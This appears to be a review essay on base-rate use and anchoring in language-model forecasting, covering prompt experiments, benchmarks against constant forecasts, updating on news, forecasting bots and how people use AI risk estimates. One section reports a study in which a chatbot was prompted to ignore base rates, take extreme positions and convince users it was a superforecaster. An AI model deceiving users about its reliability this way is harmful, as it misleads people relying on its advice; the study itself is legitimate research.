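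Another possible reason is that the software compared each prompt with the average of all 37 prompts instead of with the control. For every prompt, the published result from the main analysis is about 0.005 worse than the result from the simpler one, which matches the average prompt's advantage of about 0.005 over the control. The 37 main results also add up to almost zero, as they would if each prompt had been compared with the average. The main analysis also seems to correct for multiple testing twice. For Base Rate First, the reported test statistic of −2.07 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the prompt had no effect), but the paper gives 0.25 before correction and 0.77 after it.

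If this is right, the main analysis shows only that Base Rate First did a little better than a typical prompt, and the simpler analysis compares it with the control. But the simpler analysis treats the 390 forecasts as independent, and they probably aren't, because a question that suits a prompt probably suits it for all four models. If the models always gained and lost together, there would be only 100 independent observations, the uncertainty would double, and the gain of 0.016 would no longer be significant. Asking for a base rate probably helped these models slightly, but 100 questions were too few to be sure.

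A second study tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two early reasoning models from OpenAI, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined instructions that had worked in the first study, and others came from earlier papers or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools. Combining Base Rate First with Frequency-Based Reasoning improved the score by 0.012 in the simpler analysis, less than either had alone. Combining Base Rate First with step-by-step reasoning improved it by 0.007. After correction, no prompt was significantly better than the control in either analysis. This is rather discouraging because the researchers had chosen the instructions they combined for their success on the same questions.

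A prompt written by expert human forecasters did worst. The model had to state its odds, think of two or three related events, and give new odds assuming each one happened. This prompt worsened the score by 0.023 in the main analysis and 0.016 in the simpler one. The reasoning models responded to the prompts much as the others did, and o1's average score of 0.216 was no better than GPT-4o's 0.208.

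### Better forecasts or just lower ones

The two prompts with the best scores in the first study also produced the lowest average forecasts. Across all 37 prompts, the average forecast and the change in Brier score correlated at about 0.67, so prompts that lowered the forecasts tended to improve the score. The prompt from expert forecasters, which did so badly in the second study, produced an average forecast of 50%.

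This matters because most forecasting questions resolve No. If a model gives 45% on average and only 30% of events happen, anything that lowers its forecasts will improve its score, even if it has learned nothing about any particular question. Adding a constant d to every forecast changes the average Brier score by

d² + 2d(m − r)

where m is the average forecast and r is the share of questions that resolve Yes. Base Rate First lowered the average by 2.5 points, so d is −0.025 and m is 0.453. If r was 30%, as is typical on Metaculus, lowering every forecast by that amount would improve the score by 0.007, a little under half the gain in the simpler analysis. If r was 20%, it would account for about three-quarters, and if r was 45%, for none of it.

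A gain that came entirely from lower forecasts would still be useful, since one purpose of base rates is to correct a general tendency to overestimate. But subtracting a few points from every answer could also do that, without mentioning base rates. The instruction is more useful if it makes the model distinguish between questions. One of the 100 questions asked whether a vaccine for a certain bacterial infection would exist within a week, and another asked whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature than a week earlier. Considering how often similar events have happened should push the first forecast close to zero and leave the second near 50%. It should raise the forecast for a question such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month.

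Lower forecasts don't always score better. The prompt that combined two instructions to think about past frequencies produced an average forecast of 38.4%, but it improved scores less than either instruction alone. Researchers could separate the effect of considering base rates from the effect of lowering forecasts by reducing the control forecasts until their average matches that of the base-rate prompt, then comparing scores. They could also reword half the questions so that the usual outcome becomes Yes.

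### When the starting forecasts were already low

An earlier experiment made a similar change to the wording. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on questions from an internal prediction market where more than 2,000 Google employees traded with play money. It used 78 events that were open on 1 August 2022, just after the model's training data ended, and compared the model's forecasts with the market's on that date.

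For the base-rate strategy, the model first wrote a question about the frequency of similar events, such as how many members of the House of Representatives had stepped down early in the past 100 years. It then answered that question from memory and used the answer in its forecast. The final prompt also included a general description of how an expert forecaster works. Pratt and colleagues tested that description by itself as the "Forecaster" prompt. That description already mentioned base rates, so comparing the two prompts shows what the separate base-rate step added.

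The table gives the Brier scores for all events, for events that happened, and for events that did not. The last column, the *weighted Brier score*, is the plain average of the previous two.

| Forecaster | All events | Happened | Did not happen | Weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction market | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.175 |
| Basic prompt | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.196 |
| "Forecaster" prompt | 0.148 | 0.333 | 0.086 | 0.210 |
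| Base-rate strategy | 0.156 | 0.455 | 0.053 | 0.254 |
| Breaking the event into steps | 0.190 | 0.238 | 0.173 | 0.205 |
| Several expert personas | 0.171 | 0.218 | 0.154 | 0.186 |

The basic prompt beat the market and every strategy. Pratt and colleagues argue that this was luck, because PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities and only about a quarter of the events happened. When they rewrote each event as its opposite, the model gave low probabilities to the opposites too. On average it put 25% on an event and 60% on the event not happening, which add up to 85%. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before answering raised its forecasts, so breaking an event into steps or asking several personas made the model look worse overall but better on the events that happened.

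The base-rate strategy doesn't fit this explanation. Compared with the "Forecaster" prompt, its error fell on events that did not happen and rose sharply on events that did, so it must have lowered the forecasts. The instruction seems to have lowered forecasts in both experiments. This probably helped the 2024 models, whose forecasts averaged 45%. PaLM 2 had less room to improve, and the lower forecasts added more error on the events that happened than they removed on the others.

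Anchoring would also produce this pattern. But only about 20 of the 78 events happened, so a few very bad forecasts could explain the gap. The frequencies came from the model's memory and may have been wrong. The strategy also did worse than the "Forecaster" prompt on a second set of events, but only slightly (0.123 versus 0.121).

The weighted score exposes a model that does well by always predicting No, but it is a poor test of whether base rates help because it scores forecasters as if half of all events happened. Suppose a quarter of events happen and someone who knows this answers 25% every time. Their weighted score is 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. To get a good weighted score, forecasters have to ignore how rare the events are, so the base-rate strategy came last on this measure partly because of how the score is calculated.

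### The instruction in current agents

PaLM 2 and the models in the 38-prompt study are now several generations old. Current reasoning models may consider past frequencies without prompting, in which case the instruction would add little, but nobody seems to have repeated the study with them. Developers still include the instruction. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, tested 12 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and told all of them to "set the outside view first", anchor their initial estimate on it, and move from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes an agent whose prompt contains the same instruction, word for word.

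The prompts in *Forecast-Dojo* also include a formula for turning a count into a probability. If something happened k times in n years and t years remain, the chance that it happens at least once more is 1 − exp(−kt/n). For example, if it happened three times in ten years, the chance of at least one more event in the next six months is 14%. The formula assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate, which is more realistic for earthquakes than for coups.

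Another design keeps the outside view separate. The forecasting system in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) has OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano write one estimate from the outside view, one from the inside view and one from a contrarian view. The system averages them on the log-odds scale, so estimates of 10%, 40% and 60% would give 32%. This ensures that the base rate affects the average, but its weight is always one third, whether the historical record is excellent or nearly useless. The model then criticises the average and can change it before the final forecast.

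Ye and colleagues' results show that agents given this instruction still move away from their starting point. Each agent forecast the same event on several dates, with access only to news published by then. Between the first and last third of an event's life, the average Brier score fell from 0.670 to 0.606. This version of the score adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. The gains were about ten times as large in the periods with the most new evidence as in those with the least. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket improved much more over the same events, from 0.597 to 0.438. The agents may have updated too little, or they may have lacked information that the traders had.

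Telling a model to start from a base rate is also of limited use if the model doesn't know the base rate. When Ye and colleagues took away the search tools but kept the instruction, four of the 12 models did worse than a forecaster who gives every option the same probability. All 12 improved when they could search. The experiments varied the tools, the agent's memory and its training, but not the instruction, so they don't show how much the instruction helped.

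### An agent that must begin with a number

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, came closer to testing the instruction on current models. Their agent has to calculate a base probability first, then list whatever that number leaves out. It gives each item an odds multiplier, which plays the role of a likelihood ratio, and multiplies them all together. They compared it with an ordinary agent that searches the web, weighs the evidence in prose and states a probability. They ran both on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, using questions that resolved in April and May 2026.

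The structured agent scored better with every model on every source of questions. With GPT-5.4, its Brier score was 0.123 against 0.134 on Polymarket and 0.087 against 0.103 on Kalshi, another prediction market. But the structured agent differed from the ordinary one in several ways, so the base probability may not explain the better scores. The base probability is also often not a historical frequency. For questions about whether a share price would fall in a certain range, the agent usually assumed a standard distribution of price changes and estimated its width from past prices, option prices or both. Option prices reflect what traders expect, so a probability based on them is closer to a crowd forecast.

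Cao and colleagues tested some of the parts separately, on 37 events. The agent's base probability had a Brier score of 0.080 when it chose its statistical model before searching, and 0.088 when it searched first, even though it ran twice as many searches in the second case. This is the closest test of taking the outside view first, and it supports the usual advice. To avoid double counting, the agent also checks that the base probability doesn't already include an item, and that two items aren't the same news in different forms. Removing either check worsened the final score from 0.076 to about 0.082. Letting the model combine everything by its own judgment gave nearly the same result, 0.082, whereas Murphy found that a formula-based update did worse than free judgment. With only 37 events, differences this small could be chance.

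The agent still used the details of the case after starting from a number, and its adjustments improved the score with all three models. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, they lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.098 to 0.094 (lower is better). Cao and colleagues also had a language model compare the adjustments for share-price questions with what happened later. It judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and that GPT-5.4 exaggerated the importance of an item much more often than it understated it. Anchoring would lead to the opposite error, although a judge that knows the outcome can easily mistake bad luck for exaggeration.

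The agent also left some evidence out of its forecasts entirely. News of a ceasefire involving Iran drove a broad rise in share prices in April 2026. GPT-5.4 often found this news while searching but included it in only about half of its forecasts for shares on 22 April.

Measuring what the base-rate instruction contributes would require deleting it and changing nothing else. Murphy ran this kind of test on another part of a forecasting agent, the written summary of its beliefs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the summary raised the score from 70.2 to 73.2 on the Brier Index, where perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. With GPT-5.4 it made no clear difference, so a test of the base-rate instruction would need to cover several models too. If the instruction's effect is as small and variable as in the 38-prompt study, the test would need about 350 independent questions to have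 an 80% chance of detecting it.

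## How AI forecasts compare with the base rate in benchmarks and in use

Most of the evidence on recent models comes from benchmarks, in which researchers ask models many questions and compare their scores with that of a forecast that gives every question the same probability. If a model does worse than this constant forecast, knowing the base rate could have helped it. If it does better, it must be using information from the individual questions. But a benchmark can't show why a forecast was wrong, because a model that ignores a base rate can give the same forecast as one that never knew it. Only an experiment that supplies the base rate can distinguish the two.

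### Losing to a constant

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. Since 40% resolved Yes, always answering 40% would have earned a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, and the other four models did much worse than 0.24, although the prompt told them to consider base rates and be calibrated. Nel concluded that the models were systematically overconfident.

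Part of the failure probably comes from how the prompt asked for the forecast. The model first had to answer yes or no, and then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was yes. A model that was 90% sure of No should therefore have written 10. Nel's counts suggest that many wrote 90:

| Model | Brier score | Times it answered No | Times it gave Yes under 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
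| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.433 | 231 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on at least 230 questions. If its figures were its confidence in its own answers, its score would be about 0.25, based on Nel's averages, which is roughly level with the constant. It would still be overconfident, because it was wrong 28% of the time when it was more than 90% sure. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model whose two answers mostly agreed and the only one that beat the constant. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that models of that generation neglected base rates.

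### Cancer trials

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four newer models whether 675 phase 3 cancer trials had been completed or stopped early. The baseline gave every trial an 84.2% chance of completion, the rate among older trials. Only 75.4% of the newer trials were completed, so the baseline scored 0.193. A forecast of 75.4% for every trial would have scored 0.185.

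In the table, "recalibrated" means that Fezzi used half the trials to learn how each model's forecasts related to the outcomes, corrected the forecasts for the other half, and then repeated this with the halves swapped.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Brier score, recalibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate from older trials | 84.2% | 0.193 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 0.101 | 0.091 |
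| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 0.223 | 0.148 |

Three models beat the baseline easily, but all four predicted too few completions. Claude Opus 5.5's average forecast was almost 10 points too low. Raising all its forecasts by that amount would improve its score by about 0.009, nearly as much as full recalibration did. The base rate could therefore have corrected most of its miscalibration, but the gain would be small compared with the 0.09 by which it already beat the baseline. DeepSeek, by contrast, answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and recalibration removed a third of its error.

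These scores overstate how well the models forecast, partly because the prompt included the number of patients who actually enrolled, which tends to be low if a trial stopped early. Without the enrolment figure, the first three models scored 0.113 to 0.150, still better than the baseline. The models' memory of the trials is a bigger problem. Even after Fezzi removed the name, registry number and enrolment from the descriptions, the models gave the correct registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials.

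Fezzi therefore also tested 136 trials whose final status appeared in the registry only after GPT-5.5's training data ended, and reports how often a model rated a randomly chosen completed trial above a randomly chosen stopped one, where guessing gives 0.5. The four models scored between 0.57 and 0.72 on these trials, compared with 0.72 to 0.90 on the original trials when enrolment was left out. A model can rank trials slightly better than chance and still have a worse Brier score than the constant, so this doesn't show that the models would beat a base rate on trials they have never seen.

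The constant is also harder to beat when the outcome is more lopsided. Fezzi rescored the forecasts after dropping every stopped trial except those explicitly stopped because the treatment wasn't working. Of the remaining trials, 94% had finished, and the constant scored 0.057 while the models scored between 0.089 and 0.201. This comparison is rather unfair to the models, whose forecasts had allowed for trials stopping because of money or slow recruitment. After recalibration, all four models beat the constant, scoring 0.041 to 0.055.

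### Which questions the models do well on

Li and colleagues used a much larger set of questions, from Polymarket, and gave six models only the text of each question, with no search tools. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, a baseline that always forecast the overall share of questions resolving Yes scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, an improvement of 11% to 15%. Alibaba's older open models did worse. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.210, which is not significantly better than the baseline, and the 7B version scored 0.234.

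The researchers also split one Opus model's score into its parts. Miscalibration worsened the score by 0.012, and telling events apart improved it by 0.034, against an uncertainty term of 0.215. Correcting the model's average forecast to match the overall share of Yes outcomes could therefore have improved the score by at most 0.012. To improve more, the model would need base rates for narrower classes of events or better evidence about each case.

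Here are the scores by category for four of the models, leaving out two categories with only 14 questions each:

| Category | Questions | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Qwen2.5 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.216 |
| Crypto | 178 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.165 | 0.192 |
| Weather | 115 | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.171 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.178 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.179 |
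| Politics | 64 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.219 | 0.205 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.143 |
| Other | 745 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 0.225 |

The Claude models' scores on weather questions look good, but Li and colleagues don't report how often the questions in each category resolved Yes. If 15% of the weather questions did, always answering 15% would have scored 0.128, about the same as the models. The geopolitics scores are noisy because there were only 34 questions, and about five confident mistakes would account for the whole gap between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6. The study also has no stronger baseline than a constant forecast. Murphy, for example, built a stronger one from crowd forecasts and base rates.

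Li and colleagues found that the models' errors were more alike on events that happened after their training data ended. Among the Claude models, the correlation between squared errors rose from 0.53 to 0.75. The researchers interpret this as a shared strategy of hedging toward the base rate. Hedging would produce this pattern, since models that all answered 30% to every question would make identical errors. But models that all misread the same clue would also make similar errors, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

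### Disguised news stories

Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) disguised real events in *SocietyBench* to try to keep models from relying on memory. They replaced the names and shifted the dates in five news stories, including the US tariff increases and a conflict between the US and Iran. At 25 points in each story, a model saw what had happened so far and gave probabilities for later events. One baseline, which used no language model, answered with the frequency of similar events so far in the story. Another did the same using only the last seven days.

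On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the baselines scored 53.8 and 54.2, and six models scored between 62.5 and 75.3. But the frequencies came from a very narrow reference class, a single story with as few as 39 dated entries. Base rates are also at a disadvantage because the scale uses average absolute error, which isn't a proper score. If 30% of events happen, always answering 30% scores 58, while always answering 0% scores 70. Wang and colleagues found that the models rank in the same order under the Brier score, but they don't report this check for the baselines.

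The models also made two opposite errors. They overestimated the chance that whatever was in the news would continue. They scored worst on questions about whether an event would recur within 7 to 90 days, and excluding these raised the average score by 7.2 points. Yet they were better at forecasting events that didn't happen than events that did. The scores imply that Claude Opus 4.8 gave an average probability of 46% to events that happened and 16% to events that didn't, while GPT-5.5 gave 73.5% and 22%.

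Low forecasts like Claude's may have been sensible. Most forecasting questions resolve No, but the researchers included roughly equal numbers of true and false events. A model that based its forecasts on the usual share of Yes outcomes would lose points here because of a balance it could not have inferred.

### What searching corrects

Comparing forecasts made with and without access to the news helps show whether forecasters neglect the specifics of a case. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* made this comparison with eight models and 287 questions, all asked as of 1 July 2026. With search, the models could read only what had appeared before that date.

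Of these questions, 62% resolved Yes. Always answering 62% would have scored 51.5 on the Brier Index. Without search, the eight models scored 50.3 to 55.0, and two of them scored below 51.5. With search, they scored 51.8 to 58.4. The best of these scores corresponds to a Brier score of 0.173, compared with 0.236 for always answering 62%. On an earlier set of 300 Polymarket questions, only 22% of which resolved Yes, three models without search scored 59.1 to 61.3, and always answering with the base rate would have scored 58.4. Models without search are often only slightly more accurate than a forecaster who always answers with the base rate.

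One question was whether the Bank of Korea would keep its main interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July. Without search, the models extrapolated from a long run of unchanged rates and put the probability of another hold between 60% and 83%. With search, they found that the bank's committee had split at its last vote, that the governor had given guidance about rates and that inflation was accelerating, and every model put it at 30% or less. The bank raised the rate.

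The forecasts made without search relied on the historical record and missed what was special about this meeting, but the models had no recent news and little else to use. When the models could search, their forecasts did not stay close to the record. Moving from 60% to 30% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.5 against a hold, and moving from 83% to 30% takes a ratio of more than 11. However, these were separate runs, and the model that searched had not first forecast 60% or 83%, so the case doesn't show how a model treats a number it already has.

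The researchers called a question badly forecast if the models' average Brier score was above 0.25. Search brought the score below this threshold on 41 questions and pushed it above on 11. On another 76, the score was above the threshold with or without search. Some of those 76 may be bad luck, since a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 30% chance scores 0.49 if it happens.

The errors that search introduced don't look like anchoring on a base rate. For example, India did not launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September. Every model put the chance of a launch by that date at 40% or less when it could search only an archive of news and Wikipedia. With web search instead, four of them rose to between 50% and 75%. Two cited a launch window that had circulated on social media, and gave it more weight than the programme head's more recent statement that the launch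 would come at the end of 2026 or later.

Another case resembles choosing the wrong reference class. In forecasting whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by mid-September, the models applied a gold coin's months-long production timeline to every Trump coin. They missed a $1 coin on a faster schedule, which the Mint released in time.

### Revising a forecast when news arrives

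Other studies measure directly how models revise their forecasts. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) matched Metaculus questions with news articles to make 1,613 pairs. They asked six small open models for a forecast on a scale from 1 to 10, then asked again with the news in the prompt. They checked whether each model's forecast moved in the same direction as the human crowd's and by a similar amount.

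They conclude that models often get the direction right but move their forecasts too little. The evidence that models get the direction right is thin. With three options ("up", "down" and "no change"), the models agreed with the crowd 22% to 35% of the time, and random guessing would give 33%. The models did better when asked only which way the news should move the forecast, with the best model agreeing with the crowd 49% of the time.

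These results also don't show clearly whether the models moved too little. The main measure is the squared gap between the model's move and the crowd's, which penalises moving too far as well as not far enough. Most crowds revise by a few points at a time, which is too small a change for a 10-step scale to show. Yuan and colleagues also convert the crowd's probabilities to a scale on which 100% becomes 73%, so even a model that copied the crowd exactly would appear wrong. And the crowd had seen everything that happened between the two dates, while the model saw one article. However, giving the models all the articles from that period didn't help, and the two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd less often. Adding the human forecast to the prompt didn't measurably help either, which is some evidence that these models don't anchor on every number they are given.

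Newer studies mostly find the opposite error, overreaction to new evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested whether models that used prior knowledge poorly were sticking to it or abandoning it. A rational forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable, because the current forecast should already include any foreseeable change. Beliefs that repeatedly swing and then reverse are a sign of overreaction. Every model showed this pattern on every dataset, and the first batch of results seems to have replaced most of the prior.

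*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same in a simpler task. A model saw 40 past values of a series and forecast the next two, then forecast again after each new value. When it raised a forecast in response to a new value, the next value tended to fall below that forecast. For forecasts of real events, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports that leading agents often overstate evidence and change their probabilities without enough reason.

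Agents that keep notes can show something closer to anchoring. In *FutureSim* (2026), agents forecast events over time and can save their reasoning to a memory. Some began treating their earlier reasoning as established fact, which led to overconfident mistakes. They anchored on their own past conclusions, which may or may not have started from a base rate. An agent can therefore overreact to news and carry that overreaction into later forecasts.

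### Where bot builders get their base rates

Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 builders who had won prizes in a recent tournament for forecasting bots. Several had their bots start from human forecasts. Five had used the crowd forecast on the tournament's platform until the platform stopped providing it, partly to test bots on questions with no consensus to copy. Four used prices from markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket.

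These numbers are crowd forecasts, though the builders treat them as base rates. One builder has a bot start from the crowd's number because "a lot of information is already kind of included in" it. The bot first judges how strong that number is. If it is strong, the news should change it less. Otherwise, the bot adjusts it according to how relevant and trustworthy the news is. This is a reasonable guard against double counting, since the crowd has probably read the same news, but it depends on the model correctly judging what the crowd knew.

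The same builder pointed out that markets rarely have exactly the same question and the same rules for settling it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* found the same problem in a search of Polymarket for contracts matching the 254 questions its own agents had written. The search found 21 contracts, and only two had rules identical to those of the agents' questions. The others differed in the source that would settle the question or in what would happen after a postponement.

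A difference in deadlines matters even more. If a market gives an event a 40% chance of happening within three months, and the risk is constant over time, its chance of happening within one month is about 16%. A bot that copied the 40% would be anchoring on a forecast for a different question.

The builders couldn't easily tell whether starting from the crowd's forecast helped. One tested changes on 30 to 100 past questions, at about a dollar each, and called the results "really noisy". Another mostly reviewed forecasts that differed sharply from the crowd's, which catches the bot's wilder mistakes but misses cases where the bot and the crowd were wrong in the same way. Correcting a bot only when it disagrees with the crowd also gradually makes it agree more, whether or not the crowd is right.

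## What this means for AI systems that advise on risk

A benchmark scores a model's forecast directly, but an adviser's forecast goes to a person, who may ignore it, copy it or mix it with their own opinion. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing whether people do better with an AI adviser that uses base rates than with one that ignores them. (Schoenegger was also the first author of the study of 38 prompts.)

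In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including a US share index, the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December, and Bitcoin's *hash rate*, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Each person had to consult one of three chatbots, assigned at random, at least once. The first ran on GPT-4-Turbo, and its prompt said to act as a "superforecaster", start from the base rates of similar events and adjust for the particular case. The second ran on the same model, but its prompt said to ignore base rates, take extreme positions and "try to convince people you are actually a superforecaster". The control group got an older and weaker model, DaVinci-003, with an instruction not to give forecasts.

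The table shows the errors on each question in units of the control group's standard deviation on that question, after the researchers trimmed extreme answers. The last two columns use each group's median on each question instead of its average.

| Chatbot | Average error | Average, without hash rate | Median error | Median, without hash rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
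| Told to use base rates | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Told to ignore base rates | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Compared with the control group, people with the base-rate assistant had 24% less error on average and people with the biased assistant had 28% less, but the difference between the two was not significant. The hash-rate question had a large effect on this result. Many people seem to have forecast the price of a bitcoin instead, which is a far smaller number. The median forecast in the biased assistant's group was about 100,000 times higher, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the reductions in error were 41% for the base-rate assistant and 29% for the biased one, a significant difference, but the researchers decided to try leaving it out only after they had seen the data.

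Surprisingly, the biased assistant's bad advice helped its users. When the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the biased one was further from the truth on all six questions. It overestimated the number of commercial flights by 46%, while the other underestimated it by 4%. Yet on that question, the biased assistant's users made smaller errors than the other assistant's users, so they can't simply have copied its number. The likely reason is that people who have no idea how many flights there are can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and any plausible number protects them from that. Most of the biased assistant's advantage came from its users making fewer extreme guesses.

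The medians fit this explanation. With the hash-rate question excluded, the biased assistant almost doubled the median error, from 0.15 to 0.28, even though it lowered the average error. It seems to have helped the forecasters whose guesses were furthest off while making typical forecasters less accurate.

The experiment doesn't show that base-rate neglect in an adviser is harmless. The control chatbot differed from the other two in ability and, unlike them, refused to give numbers, and nobody forecast without a chatbot. The biased prompt combined base-rate neglect with overconfidence and deception, so we can't isolate the effect of the neglect. Because people didn't forecast before the conversation, we can't tell how much the advice changed their forecasts.

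### How people use an AI's estimate

Other experiments did record people's own estimates before showing them the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In their second estimates, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with a ten-second countdown.

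The researchers call this a moderate anchoring effect, but note that giving independent advice about half the weight is generally rational. When the experts had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with the AI's advice. The effect on decisions was less encouraging. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one kind of DNA sequencing, so the researchers checked which side of 25% each estimate fell on. In 560 assessments, experts followed the AI across that line 67 times, and 38 of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, since experts don't give identical estimates two weeks apart and no group repeated the task without the AI.

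Wrong risk estimates, compared with good ones, do more harm to people with less experience. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast-imaging reports with the line "AI estimated malignancy risk: XX%" and a sentence interpreting the figure. In some reports the figure agreed with expert opinion, and in others it was 33 to 80 percentage points off. Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a good figure and 45.3% with a bad one. For more advanced trainees, the rates were 90.7% and 89.3%. The study had no version without an AI figure, so we don't know how much of the beginners' gap came from good figures helping them and how much from bad ones misleading them.

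People also respond strangely to advice without a number. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and people could revise their answer. If the recommendation is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, then by Bayes' theorem someone at 50% should move to 75%, but someone at 5% should move only to 14%. In the experiment, people moved furthest when they had been most confident of the opposite answer. Those who already leaned clearly toward the AI's answer hardly moved, although independent agreement should have made them more confident. The patterns were the same whether or not people knew how accurate the AI was.

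A person who thinks a risk is 3% and hears only "high risk" may therefore change their estimate too much, because the words don't show how strong the evidence is. In other settings, people give an AI's probability too little weight. Kovach and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and others in which radiologists underweighted AI predictions relative to their own judgment. Similarly, some American judges receive a statistical risk score for each defendant, which is close to a base rate for people with similar records. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), such scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

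The evidence on whether people should see an AI's view before or after forming their own is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people more when they came before the reviews than after, while the reviews themselves were equally influential in either order. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to see an AI's opinion on difficult cases either before or after giving their own. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026)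 found only one study of the order of advice among the 45 it reviewed.

An adviser's confidence can also affect how people judge later cases on their own. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, knowing that half were. They then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, many of them near 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts.

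When the novices later worked without the AI, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated. On the average fitted curve, when people in this group said 90%, the true rate was about 68% before they saw the AI and about 77% afterwards. They didn't get significantly better than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from non-cancerous ones. Half the cells were cancerous, so the cautious probabilities were also the closest to the base rate.

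### A decision with a threshold

A cautious adviser can lead people to the wrong decision, even though it may be a good teacher. Suppose a precaution costs 10,000 and prevents a loss of 100,000. Without it, the expected loss is 100,000 times the probability of the event, so the precaution is worth buying if the probability is above 10%.

Suppose the base rate is 2% and the evidence multiplies the odds by 9. The odds rise from 2:98 to 18:98, a probability of 15.5%, which is high enough to justify buying a precaution. An adviser that gives the evidence half its weight in log-odds multiplies the odds by only 3 and estimates 5.8%, which is too low to justify the precaution, so you do nothing. If the evidence really is worth only a factor of 3, then 5.8% is correct and you should do nothing, but an adviser that ignores the base rate starts from even odds and estimates 75%.

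| | Evidence × 9, adviser underweights it | Evidence × 3, adviser ignores the base rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right figure | 15.5%: act | 5.8%: do nothing |
| Adviser's figure | 5.8%: do nothing | 75%: act |
| Expected cost of the mistake | 5,517 | 4,231 |
| Expected increase in Brier score | 0.01 | 0.48 |

By the Brier score, the second error is about 50 times worse than the first, but it costs the user less money. A benchmark that ranks advisers by average Brier score could therefore favour one that leads to more expensive decisions. An error matters to the user when it moves the forecast across the threshold, as with the pathologists and the 25% line.

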